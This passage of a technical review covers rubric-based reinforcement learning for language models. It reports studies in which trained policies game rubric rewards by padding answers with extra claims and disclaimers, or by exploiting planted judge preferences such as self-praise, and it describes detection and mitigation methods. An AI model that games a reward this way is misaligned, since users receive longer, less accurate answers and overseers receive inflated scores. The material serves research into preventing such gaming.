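Mahmoud and colleagues also used the strong-judge medical run to test the rubrics themselves. They gave the panel a pair of answers to each of 500 questions, one from the untrained base model and one from the final policy. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. Both methods produced a clear majority preference on 432 questions. On 304 of these, most judges preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric and the base model when they did not. The reverse happened on 8 questions.

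The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The policy had learned to write something like the long list of interactions, and doing so earned credit under the rubric.

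This is the best available evidence that a rubric can be gamed even when the judge is careful, but the rubric-free judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long answer with several wrong items below a shorter, fully accurate one. A physician might well agree with that preference, but it makes the result less surprising. The factual correctness score also depended on the number of false claims, with one or two earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1, so a longer answer could score lower even if the same share of its claims were false.

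The share of claims that were false seems to have stayed about the same. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions across eight checkpoints, using 500 questions to measure length and 200 to check claims. They compared answers only with other answers to the same question, so that hard questions would not distort the results. Answers that met more of the criteria requiring them to include something tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the percentage of claims that were false barely changed (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. Such answers are still worse for patients, since one false claim about a drug can do harm however many true ones surround it.

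The rubrics gave the policy a strong incentive to make more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to sort 12,956 criteria by what they check. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight. More than half of that was for specific statements, such as a particular fact about plasma volume in pregnancy, and the rest was for lists, topics, disclaimers and style. Absence-based criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding something, carried 8.6%, and the remainder fit neither group. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead or ramble.

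During training, the policy's success on presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Weighted by each group's share of the rubric, the presence-based criteria added about 13.4 points to the score and the absence-based criteria subtracted about 0.2, so practically all of the improvement came from including more content. Safety disclaimers, which are about the easiest thing for a model to add, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

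An absence-based criterion can also be too weak to discourage padding even when it has a reasonable weight. One criterion in the collection requires that an answer contain no medically incorrect statements. Suppose such a criterion is worth $\lambda$ points, and each claim in an answer is false with probability $e$, independently of the others. An answer with $n$ claims then earns $\lambda(1-e)^n$ points from this criterion on average, and one more claim costs

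$$\lambda(1-e)^n - \lambda(1-e)^{n+1} = \lambda e(1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.1$, the first claim lowers the expected score by 10% of $\lambda$, and the twenty-first lowers it by about 1.2%. By then the answer has probably already lost the points, so another error would probably not lower the score further. If each extra claim still has some chance of meeting another presence-based criterion, a policy that already writes long answers scores best by making them longer.

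HealthBench has more absence-based criteria, which carry 22.5% of the weight against 76.1% for presence-based ones, and the conflict was milder there. Rubric-free judges lowered their overall rating from 4.64 to 4.41, compared with a drop of more than a point on the RubricHub questions. This fits the explanation, but both results come from the same trained policy, which had never trained on HealthBench's rubrics. Nobody has yet varied the share of absence-based criteria in training while holding everything else fixed.

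The HealthBench result also complicates the earlier finding about strong judges. The strong-judge policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to about 0.31, which Mahmoud and colleagues take as outside evidence that its answers improved. But judges working without the rubrics rated the answers as slightly worse than before. Both results can be accurate, because HealthBench also uses rubrics and gives most of its weight to what an answer includes.

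Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence about presence-based criteria as correlational. They trained each policy only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. No human experts compared the trained policy's answers with the base model's, so the claim that quality fell depends on the judgments of three language models, which may share a bias toward short answers.

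### Which shortcuts a policy finds first

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which shortcut a policy will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting one. Their test environment, CHERRL, has two judges. One grades the answer against the rubric in the usual way, and the other checks only for a chosen feature, such as praise of the answer by the answer itself. The reward is

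$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The policy trains on $r$, while the experimenters track $r_{\text{clean}}$ separately. They date the start of hacking to the first step at which the two rewards have separated and the planted feature is common among the highest-scoring answers.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of four planted preferences on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medicine. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. In the other two runs, the policy never exploited the preference, which was for blessing phrases on VerInstruct and for a special format on HealthBench. They suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find them.

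The timing depended on how often the feature already accompanied successful answers. To measure this, they took the answers from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and divided the odds that a successful answer had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. If half of the successful answers and a third of the unsuccessful ones contained a phrase, the odds would be 1 and 0.5, and this odds ratio would be 2. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

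| Tasks | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Special format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

In both sets of tasks, a lower ratio goes with a later start. One plausible reason is that training reinforces everything in a successful answer, so a feature that often appears in good answers spreads before the policy has learned that it earns a bonus. The evidence comes from only six runs of one small model, but the order stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

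Once hacking had begun, the shortcut usually gained at least 40 percentage points in the next 100 steps. The special format was an exception, which may have been because it was harder for the model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

The planted preferences also differed in how much they reduced real ability. Training on HealthBench with no planted preference raised the policy's score there from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for specific words the score reached 44.4, and with a bonus for blessing phrases it reached 43.2, both slightly above the starting score. With a bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1.

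CHERRL plants the fault in the judge, so its experiments don't show how policies exploit a rubric that a judge applies correctly. But a poorly chosen criterion also gives a fixed bonus for a feature. If the same pattern holds, the first criteria to lose their value would be those that reward features like headings and disclaimers, which often accompany good answers at the start of training and are easy to add to bad ones. These criteria also look the most reasonable when an author checks a rubric against ordinary answers.

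### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is a better judge, which reduces judge error. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, it also reduced the drop in the overall rating from rubric-free judges. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even in the strong-judge science run, the best case, rubric-free judges preferred the trained policy on only 37.6% of questions. Strong judges are also expensive when a policy writes 16 answers to every question. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

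#### Stopping early

If quality peaks partway through training, a developer can keep the policy from that point, provided they can tell when it happened. The training reward is no help, because it goes on rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in view and without it:

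$$\Delta^{(t)} = \text{average of }\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell^{\text{cond}}(o)\right].$$

Here $o$ is an answer, and $\ell$ is its average log-probability per token. "Cond" means the policy is given the rubric, and "prompt" means it is given only the question. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write, from the question alone, the answers it would write if it had the rubric.

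In all four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel reward (0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. In tests on policies of three sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel reward, while stopping at the training reward's peak lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. Using the gap to decide when to stop therefore helped, but only slightly.

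This method can't detect a gameable rubric, because it compares the policy with a version of itself instructed to satisfy the rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap between the two kept closing until the end of training, so a developer who trusted it would have kept going, even though judges without a rubric preferred the base model to the trained one. The measurements also show that the base model, with the medical rubric in its instructions, already earned a panel reward of 0.75, about twice the highest reward the weak-judge policy reached without seeing the rubric.

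Wang and colleagues instead built an AI agent that searches the training logs for the start of hacking. The best version's estimate was within 16 steps of the reference date in five of the six CHERRL runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Because the agent examines the answers, it could in principle detect padding that a rubric rewards, but the tests included only planted judge preferences.

#### Penalising errors

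The direct response to an incomplete rubric is to add criteria that subtract points. A 5-point penalty for any false claim about an interaction would lower the long list's score from 10 to 5, below answer A. If the policy then removed the false entries and kept the other twenty-eight, its score would return to 10, so the rubric would also need a penalty for irrelevant material. The penalty for false claims would work better if it applied to each false claim, because an all-or-nothing penalty has the weakness described above.

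Penalties are also harder for the judge to apply. The judge can tell whether an answer mentions the kidneys just by reading it, but has to know about everything the answer mentions to check that nothing in it is false. Mahmoud and colleagues list targeted penalties as a next step and have not tested them. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention RIFL, an existing method that adds a fixed set of penalties for known tricks, but they preferred to leave the rubric as it is and avoid the work of writing such penalties.

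#### Rubric Dropout

At each training step, their own method removes a random fraction $f$ of a rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all attempts at a question with the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. Because the selection changes from step to step, a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the reward only some of the time.

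Yang, Guo and colleagues explain the intended effect with a short calculation. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between an attempt's verdict on criterion $k$ and the average verdict in its group. Before the division by the standard deviation, the attempt's advantage is proportional to $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the resulting advantage $\tilde u$ has

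$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[\tilde u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2.$$

On average, dropout only shrinks the advantage by a constant factor, which GRPO's division cancels, but it also adds noise. If two attempts are each 5 points ahead of their group, one because of a single 5-point criterion and the other because of five 1-point criteria, then with $f = 0.5$ the variance is 6.25 for the first and 1.25 for the second. Noisy rewards slow learning, so the policy should learn one-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this explanation as intuition, not an established mechanism.

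The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for training Qwen3 models of three sizes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge for evaluation. The medical tests used the hard part of HealthBench, and the science tests used ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

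| Model size | Field | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout often helped in these runs, did no clear harm, and required no extra judging. At a rate of 60%, the largest model's medical score was half a point lower than without dropout, but each condition was run only once, so the smaller differences could be chance. An alternative that gives more weight to the criteria on which attempts differ scored 27.0%, which was worse than making no change.

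Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On the science questions, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with a 50% dropout rate. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a policy scoring 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is most useful to a developer who has no reliable signal for when to stop training.

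Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria reward the same thing and each drops out independently half the time, both are absent only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout therefore groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It raised the stronger judge's scores further in both fields and at every model size.

Neither version would penalise the long list of interactions, because an answer that meets every criterion scores 100% on any selection of criteria. The calculation above even favours such an answer, since its lead comes from many criteria, while the noise most affects an answer whose whole advantage is a single important warning. The experiments show that dropout reduces undeserved credit from a weak judge, but they could not reveal this problem because the stronger judge also graded with rubrics. It is unknown whether readers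 without a rubric would prefer the resulting answers.

#### Repairing the rubric beforehand

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, turn the RIFT experts' question into a procedure. In their method, RubricArmor, one language model both attacks and repairs a rubric before training begins. As attacker, it writes an answer meant to get full marks despite a serious defect. One judge grades the answer against the rubric, and a second checks that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse. If the answer passes both checks, the model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds, ending early if the rubric stops changing.

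In one of their examples, a user asks for the capital of France, and the answer says Paris but places it in Asia. The machine-written rubric checks only the city's name, so the answer gets full marks until a repair adds the missing check. In another, a vague criterion requires a definition of convergence without saying what the definition must contain, so a wrong one passes. An attacker working on the ibuprofen rubric would probably find the long list within a round or two.

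Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer the higher score in 77.09% of cases on average, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, accuracy was 71.69%, and on one set of difficult chat questions it was lower than with the unrepaired rubrics. Repairs for imagined defects can evidently penalise good answers. Longer rubrics don't explain the improvement, since the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests.

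They then trained three policies on 2,000 user questions with rubrics from RubricArmor and four other methods. RubricArmor's policies did best on 13 of 15 measures. Most of these measures are win rates, for which a judge compares whole answers, so they are less open to the objection that policies are being scored with the same rubrics used to train them. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, one competing method won slightly more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, 39.99% against RubricArmor's 39.64%. After a correction for answer length, RubricArmor led 33.64% to 31.89%, which suggests that its policy relied less on padding.

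This evidence about gaming is still indirect, because Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not track how rubric scores and independent judgments diverged during training. The better results might come from rubrics that cover more of each task rather than ones that are harder to exploit. The attacker also looks for tricks only before training, and a policy could find others over thousands of attempts.

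## Low discrimination: rubrics that give good and bad answers similar scores

A rubric that gives nearly the same score to every answer is useless for telling which answer or model is better, even if the judge grades carefully and no policy exploits the rubric.

RIFT calls this failure Low Signal. To test for it, *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tells annotators to imagine three to five answers, from weak to excellent, and ask whether the rubric would give them clearly different scores. The table applies this test to two invented rubrics for the ibuprofen question. One is the original rubric, which has four criteria. The other is generic and gives four points for a polite tone, four for staying on topic and two for clear writing.

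| Answer, from weak to excellent | Original rubric | Generic rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Says the two drugs are safe together and suggests a pharmacist for any worries | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Answer B: headings, paracetamol and a pharmacist | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Answer A: the risk and paracetamol | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| The risk, who is most vulnerable, paracetamol and a pharmacist | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The generic rubric fails because a dangerous answer scores as highly as an excellent one. A simple warning sign, according to Aich and colleagues, is that someone could paste the rubric into many unrelated tasks with little change. Specific criteria can also fail to separate answers. Some are so easy that any answer on the topic meets them, and others, such as requiring a warning that only pregnant users need, apply only in situations that don't arise. No good answer would meet a criterion that requires a dose suited to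 the user's kidney function if the user never mentioned it.

Even a perfect judge would give all four answers 1.0 every time under the generic rubric, so judge noise doesn't cause the tie. The problem also differs from that of a gameable rubric, which can rank a padded answer above a better one.

### Reliable criteria that separate nothing

In a benchmark of financial reports, many reliable criteria were uninformative. For *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected reports from ten AI research products on each of 104 user questions, and had language models write 14,450 candidate criteria from those reports. They kept a criterion only if all three judge models agreed about all ten reports, which left 3,687. Of these, 1,087 didn't distinguish the products at all, because either all ten reports met the criterion (1,056) or none did (31).

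Removing those criteria left the ranking of the products unchanged and widened the gap between the best and worst from 25.63 to 36.35 percentage points. A criterion that every product meets adds the same amount to each total, so removing it can't change the order. The gap had to widen because each total was then divided by 2,600 criteria instead of 3,687. It is therefore not evidence that the remaining criteria measure quality better. Dropping constant criteria mainly saves judging costs. If the judge is less consistent than this panel, it also removes a source of error, because a mistaken verdict on a constant criterion creates a false difference between products.

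Expert-written rubrics can also fail to separate good answers from bad ones. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 30 legal tasks and their rubrics from Harvey, a legal AI company, and prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers judged the work both by scoring it with the rubrics and by choosing the better of two pieces. The order from the lawyers' choices had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the order from rubric scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The difference was smaller for single judgments. Choices favoured the intended winner 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%, where chance is 50%. Language models acting as graders showed the same pattern.

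The intended order is open to dispute, since the prompts may have changed qualities that the rubrics were never meant to reward. But a lawyer with over 30 years' experience judged the differences realistic, and the lawyers' choices matched the intended order. Evidently, lawyers comparing two documents notice something that has little effect on these rubric scores.

### Item response theory

Constant criteria are the extreme case of low discrimination. Most criteria separate some answers well and others badly. Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, describes which answers each criterion separates well. For a rubric, researchers can treat AI models as the test takers and criteria as the items, in place of an exam's pupils and questions.

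The theory gives each model an ability $\theta$, an unobserved number that summarises how good its answers are. Analysts usually fix the scale so that the average model has an ability of 0 and the standard deviation is 1. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model's answer meets criterion $j$ is

$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}.$$

The difficulty $b_j$ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination $a_j$ is how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. From a table of which models met which criteria, a program estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those verdicts most probable.

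If a criterion has $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, a model with an ability of −0.5 meets it 32% of the time and a model at 0.5 meets it 68% of the time, a difference of 36 percentage points. Two much better models, at 2 and 3, are also one unit of ability apart, but they meet it 95% and 99% of the time, a difference of only about 4 points.

The theory expresses this as the information that a criterion provides at each level of ability:

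$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr).$$

This is the square of the curve's slope, $aP(1-P)$, divided by the variance of a single verdict, $P(1-P)$. A criterion is informative where a small change in ability changes the outcome a lot compared with chance variation. If the criteria provide separate evidence, which near-duplicates don't, their information adds up, and the standard error of a model's estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total. The last column shows how many criteria like this one an evaluator would need for a standard error of 0.5.

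| Ability | Chance of meeting the criterion | Information | Criteria needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 8 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.10 | 40 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.02 | 164 |

The criterion loses nearly all its value for comparing models as their ability rises from 0 to 3, even though its wording stays the same. This loss is called saturation, and it happens sooner for a steep criterion than for a gentle one. For a gentler criterion with $a = 0.7$, information is only 0.12 at ability 0 but still 0.05 at ability 3, twice that of the steeper criterion.

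Whole benchmarks saturate in the same way. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) divides the range of scores among the top models by the uncertainty in those scores. It treats a benchmark with a ratio of 0.30 as no longer able to separate its top models, and one with a ratio of 1.23, whose top scores span 11.4 points, as still able to do so.

Some benchmark authors try to avoid saturation by choosing hard tasks. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), which tests clinical reasoning, keeps a task only if three leading models average below 0.60 on its rubric. But a low average doesn't guarantee that a task separates models. On one of its five tasks the average was 0.09, so no model could have scored above 0.27, even if the other two scored zero. Tasks that the compared models pass about half the time give the most information, and tasks they pass more or less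 often give less.

### Choosing criteria by the information they provide

In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to selecting criteria. Several of them had worked on FinResearchBench II, and they argue that its filters are too crude. The filter that removes constant criteria treats a criterion that one product in ten meets the same as one that five in ten meet, although verdicts vary much more on the second. It also ignores which products meet a criterion, so it keeps one that only the weakest product meets.

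The requirement that judges be unanimous has a different flaw. It becomes stricter as more products are compared, because even good judges sometimes make mistakes and every extra product is another chance for one of them to disagree. When Chen and colleagues tested the same 843 criteria with different numbers of products, the share that passed both filters peaked at 22.2% with four products and fell to 15.7% with twelve.

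Their replacement has three steps. The first estimates how measurable each criterion is, meaning how consistently judges apply it. If all judges agree on $n$ of $N$ outputs, the estimate is $(n+1)/(N+2)$. In the strictest setting, a criterion needs at least 0.80. Agreement on nine of ten reports gives 10/12, or 0.83, so the criterion stays, though the old rule would have dropped it. Agreement on eight gives 0.75, which is too low.

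The second step fits the item response model. The third picks criteria one at a time, each time adding the one that most increases

$$U(S) = \sum_g \pi_g \log\bigl(1 + I_S(\theta_g)\bigr),$$

where $S$ is the set chosen so far, $I_S(\theta_g)$ is its total information at ability level $\theta_g$, and $\pi_g$ is the weight of that level. The logarithm makes information worth less where the set already has plenty. Adding 0.5 at a level that has none raises the logarithm by 0.41, but adding it where the set already has 4 raises it by only 0.10. The method therefore favours criteria that cover neglected levels of ability.

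To test the method, Chen and colleagues repeatedly split the criteria at random into two halves. They chose criteria from one half and checked whether these ranked the systems in the same order as the other half did. On financial questions that ask for a recommendation, the method needed 49 criteria to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 across 15 systems, while random selection needed 131. On questions about evidence, the method needed 28 and random selection needed 51. The random draws already excluded constant criteria, so the reduction comes from choosing well among the criteria that vary.

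Differences in discrimination probably account for little of the saving. In five of the six sets of verdicts, a simpler model in which every criterion has the same $a$ did better on standard statistical measures for choosing between models. With so few systems, a criterion's difficulty can be estimated roughly, but the steepness of its curve hardly at all. Chen and colleagues accept this and credit the gains on small leaderboards mainly to choosing criteria of suitable difficulty.

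They also report better agreement with human labels on JudgmentBench, where the measurability step alone raised kappa from 0.604 to 0.743. Judges and humans agreed more often about the remaining criteria, as expected after dropping the ones that judges find hard to apply. This doesn't show that the remaining criteria separate good legal work from bad. In a separate analysis of the same benchmark, their scores for the three levels of quality averaged 0.574, 0.583 and 0.612, a range of less than 0.04.

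### Checking where a rubric is precise

The same model can show which answers a rubric separates well. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate rerankers, programs that reorder search results so that the most relevant come first, with documents as the test takers. A judge model first compares documents ten at a time, which orders them finely within each search but gives no common scale across searches. The judge then checks each document against the same five yes-or-no criteria, which the item response model uses to put all the searches on one scale. This raised the correlation between a search's average score and its average grade by human annotators from 0.538 to 0.795.

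The criteria should become harder from first to last, and on NanoBEIR, a collection of search tests, they did.

| What the document must do | Discrimination | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Be on the topic of the search | 1.17 | −2.57 |
| Contain specific, useful information | 1.05 | −2.00 |
| Discuss the particular thing or detail named | 0.94 | −0.25 |
| Answer the question directly | 1.16 | 0.71 |
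| Treat the topic in depth | 0.69 | 4.12 |

Schmidt and colleagues run six checks on a fitted rubric, none of which needs human labels. They check whether the difficulties rise as intended, which criterion discriminates most, whether any criteria overlap, and how much the spread of scores varies between searches. They also measure the share of documents that fall below the easiest criterion or above the direct-answer one. The sixth check, information efficiency, is the rubric's average information at the top ten documents divided by its maximum anywhere on the scale. A value of 1 would mean that the rubric is most precise for the documents that matter most.

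Efficiency ranged from 0.52 to 0.75 on three collections. It was only 0.35 with one judge and 0.45 with the other on TREC-DL, a benchmark with relevance grades from assessors at NIST, the American standards agency. On that benchmark, the rubric was most informative about documents below the top ten. With one judge, the in-depth criterion had a difficulty of 7.27, so almost no document met it. Schmidt and colleagues refitted the model with every possible subset of the five criteria and found that dropping the one on useful information raised efficiency from 0.407 to 0.446, which suggests that a shorter rubric can be more precise where precision is needed.

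The researchers also tried sixteen rubrics with five prompts for the comparison stage, and counted how often a clear difference between two rerankers changed direction. This happened in 20 of 6,004 cases. A rubric made only of easy criteria caused 17 of the reversals, one made only of hard criteria caused 2, and one that ignored the search query caused 1. These counts probably understate the damage an all-easy rubric would do as the only source of scores, because here the comparisons fixed the order within each search and the rubric could only change the scale.

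Schmidt and colleagues warn that a rubric can pass all of these checks and still miss aspects of relevance. They describe the share of reranker pairs that a method separates as "resolution, not validity". On NanoBEIR, an alternative way of scaling the scores that ignored the rubric separated 68.6% of pairs, compared with 63.5% for their own method.

### Criteria that better answers fail more often

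If the ibuprofen rubric's author had mistakenly required answers to say that the two drugs are safe together, weak models would meet the criterion more often than strong ones, so its curve would fall as ability rises and its slope, $a$, would be negative. The information formula squares $a$, so the criterion would still count as informative, and the filter for constant criteria would not remove it. Chen and colleagues therefore propose excluding any criterion with a negative slope. But the fitting procedure in their experiments allows only positive slopes, so the fitted curve for a criterion like this could at best be nearly flat.

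*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) suggests that when stronger models do worse on an item in a benchmark with an answer key, the item usually has a wrong key or no clear best answer. Land and Bikel fitted a four-parameter item response model to the results of 114 AI models on seven benchmarks. One parameter is a ceiling, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model gives the keyed answer. They fitted each item with the ceiling at 1 and again at 0, and flagged it if 0 fitted better, which means that stronger models are less likely to give the keyed answer. Of the 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key. In one, the answer marked as better claims that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan.

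These percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which classified each key as wrong or not after being given the judgments of several strong models. Strong models therefore influenced both the flags and the verdicts on them, which may make the method look more accurate than it is. Rubric criteria also differ from answer keys, since a criterion can be correct and still favour weaker models.

### The assumption of a single quality

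The reason is that answers can be good in different ways. The model above gives each test taker a single ability. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies the theory to training rewards, states that this requires the criteria to be "monotone indicators of a shared target", meaning that improving on that target must never make an answer less likely to meet a criterion.

Completeness and brevity often violate this condition, because adding material tends to help one and hurt the other. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied mostly reward answers for including things. If an item response model were fitted to such rubrics, its ability estimates would probably reflect mostly how much an answer includes. A sound criterion against irrelevant material would then look faulty, because the models with the highest estimated ability would fail it most often. A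 filter for negative slopes would remove this criterion, which is one of the few that discourage padding, so a person needs to read a criterion with a negative slope before deleting it.

Land and Bikel found a mild version of the same problem in reward models, which developers train to score answers. These models did better on benchmarks of human preference than their overall ability predicted, and worse on factual ones, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 units of ability. A single score for such a model therefore overstates its factual skill and understates its skill at matching human preferences.

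Some measurement models include several abilities, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest one that would score correctness and safety separately. It would rank one answer above another only if that answer was at least as good on both and better on one. Such a model would leave many pairs of answers unranked and need more data. Chen and colleagues assume a single dominant ability and leave models with several abilities to future work.

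### A safety criterion that every model meets

Suppose someone adds a 5-point criterion to the ibuprofen rubric requiring that the answer not tell the reader to stop taking lisinopril, and every current model meets it. The criterion gives no information for ranking these models, and it narrows the gaps between their scores. Answer A's score rises from 0.7 to 12/15, or 0.80, and B's rises from 0.5 to 10/15, or 0.67. Any method that selects criteria for discrimination would drop it. CalibratedRubric also weights each criterion in proportion to its information, so a criterion that nearly every model meets would get almost no weight, however serious a failure would be.

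This kind of filter may be especially likely to remove safety criteria. Before fitting their model, Land and Bikel removed the 8% of items on which every generative model gave the same answer. The models got most of these items right, and a large share of them were safety tests.

The criterion may still be important. If 300 answers contain no failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%, since a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations. A later version of the model might also start giving this advice, and a rubric without the criterion would not detect it. A criterion can also be informative but unimportant. The point for headings would be an example if stronger models happened to use headings more often than weaker ones.

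Chen and colleagues recognise that information is the wrong goal for safety-critical questions. They suggest choosing the criteria that minimise the expected harm from violations that go unnoticed,

$$\sum_j \ell_j \Pr(\text{false pass}_j),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the cost of violating criterion $j$ and a false pass is a violation that the evaluation misses. They haven't tested this, because their benchmarks contain no estimates of those costs.

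A simpler option is to keep the safety criterion as a penalty that subtracts 5 points when an answer violates it and adds nothing otherwise. The scoring formula leaves penalties out of the denominator, so A and B keep their scores of 0.7 and 0.5, and the rubric ranks current models as well as it did before. An answer that matched A but also told the reader to stop taking lisinopril would score 0.2.

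## Low discrimination in training: when the reward cannot rank a model's attempts

A criterion that every model meets does not change the order of a leaderboard. Ties do more harm in training, because GRPO learns only from differences in score between attempts at the same question. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at the ibuprofen question and all of them score 0.7. Every score equals the average and the standard deviation is zero, so GRPO's formula would divide zero by zero. Training programs set the advantages to zero instead, and the policy learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all eight answers are dangerous and score 0.2.

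Attempts with the same score can have quite different strengths. On the original rubric, an attempt that names the risk and suggests paracetamol scores 0.7, and so does one that names the risk and recommends a pharmacist. More seriously, an attempt that only names the risk ties at 0.5 with answer B, which doesn't mention the risk. The four criteria allow 16 patterns of verdicts but only 11 different scores.

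Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, measured how often criteria fail to separate attempts. They sampled groups of answers to 1,300 questions from two models that had not yet trained on the rubrics. In each group, 17–26% of the criteria were met by every attempt and another 20–33% by none. These criteria drop out of the advantages. The rubric writer's weights did not predict which criteria would separate attempts, and about half of the most heavily weighted criteria failed to do so.

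As a policy improves, more criteria are met by every attempt. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) followed groups of attempts through training and found that ties came from rubrics whose criteria every attempt now met, and almost never from a rubric that every attempt failed.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Rewards that are close together but not tied can also slow learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this through reward variance, which measures how far apart the rewards are for the answers a policy is likely to give. For two answers $y$ and $y'$ drawn independently from the policy, it equals

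$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\right].$$

They proved that the time a policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance averaged over the training questions. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The same minimum applies to the time needed to raise true quality.

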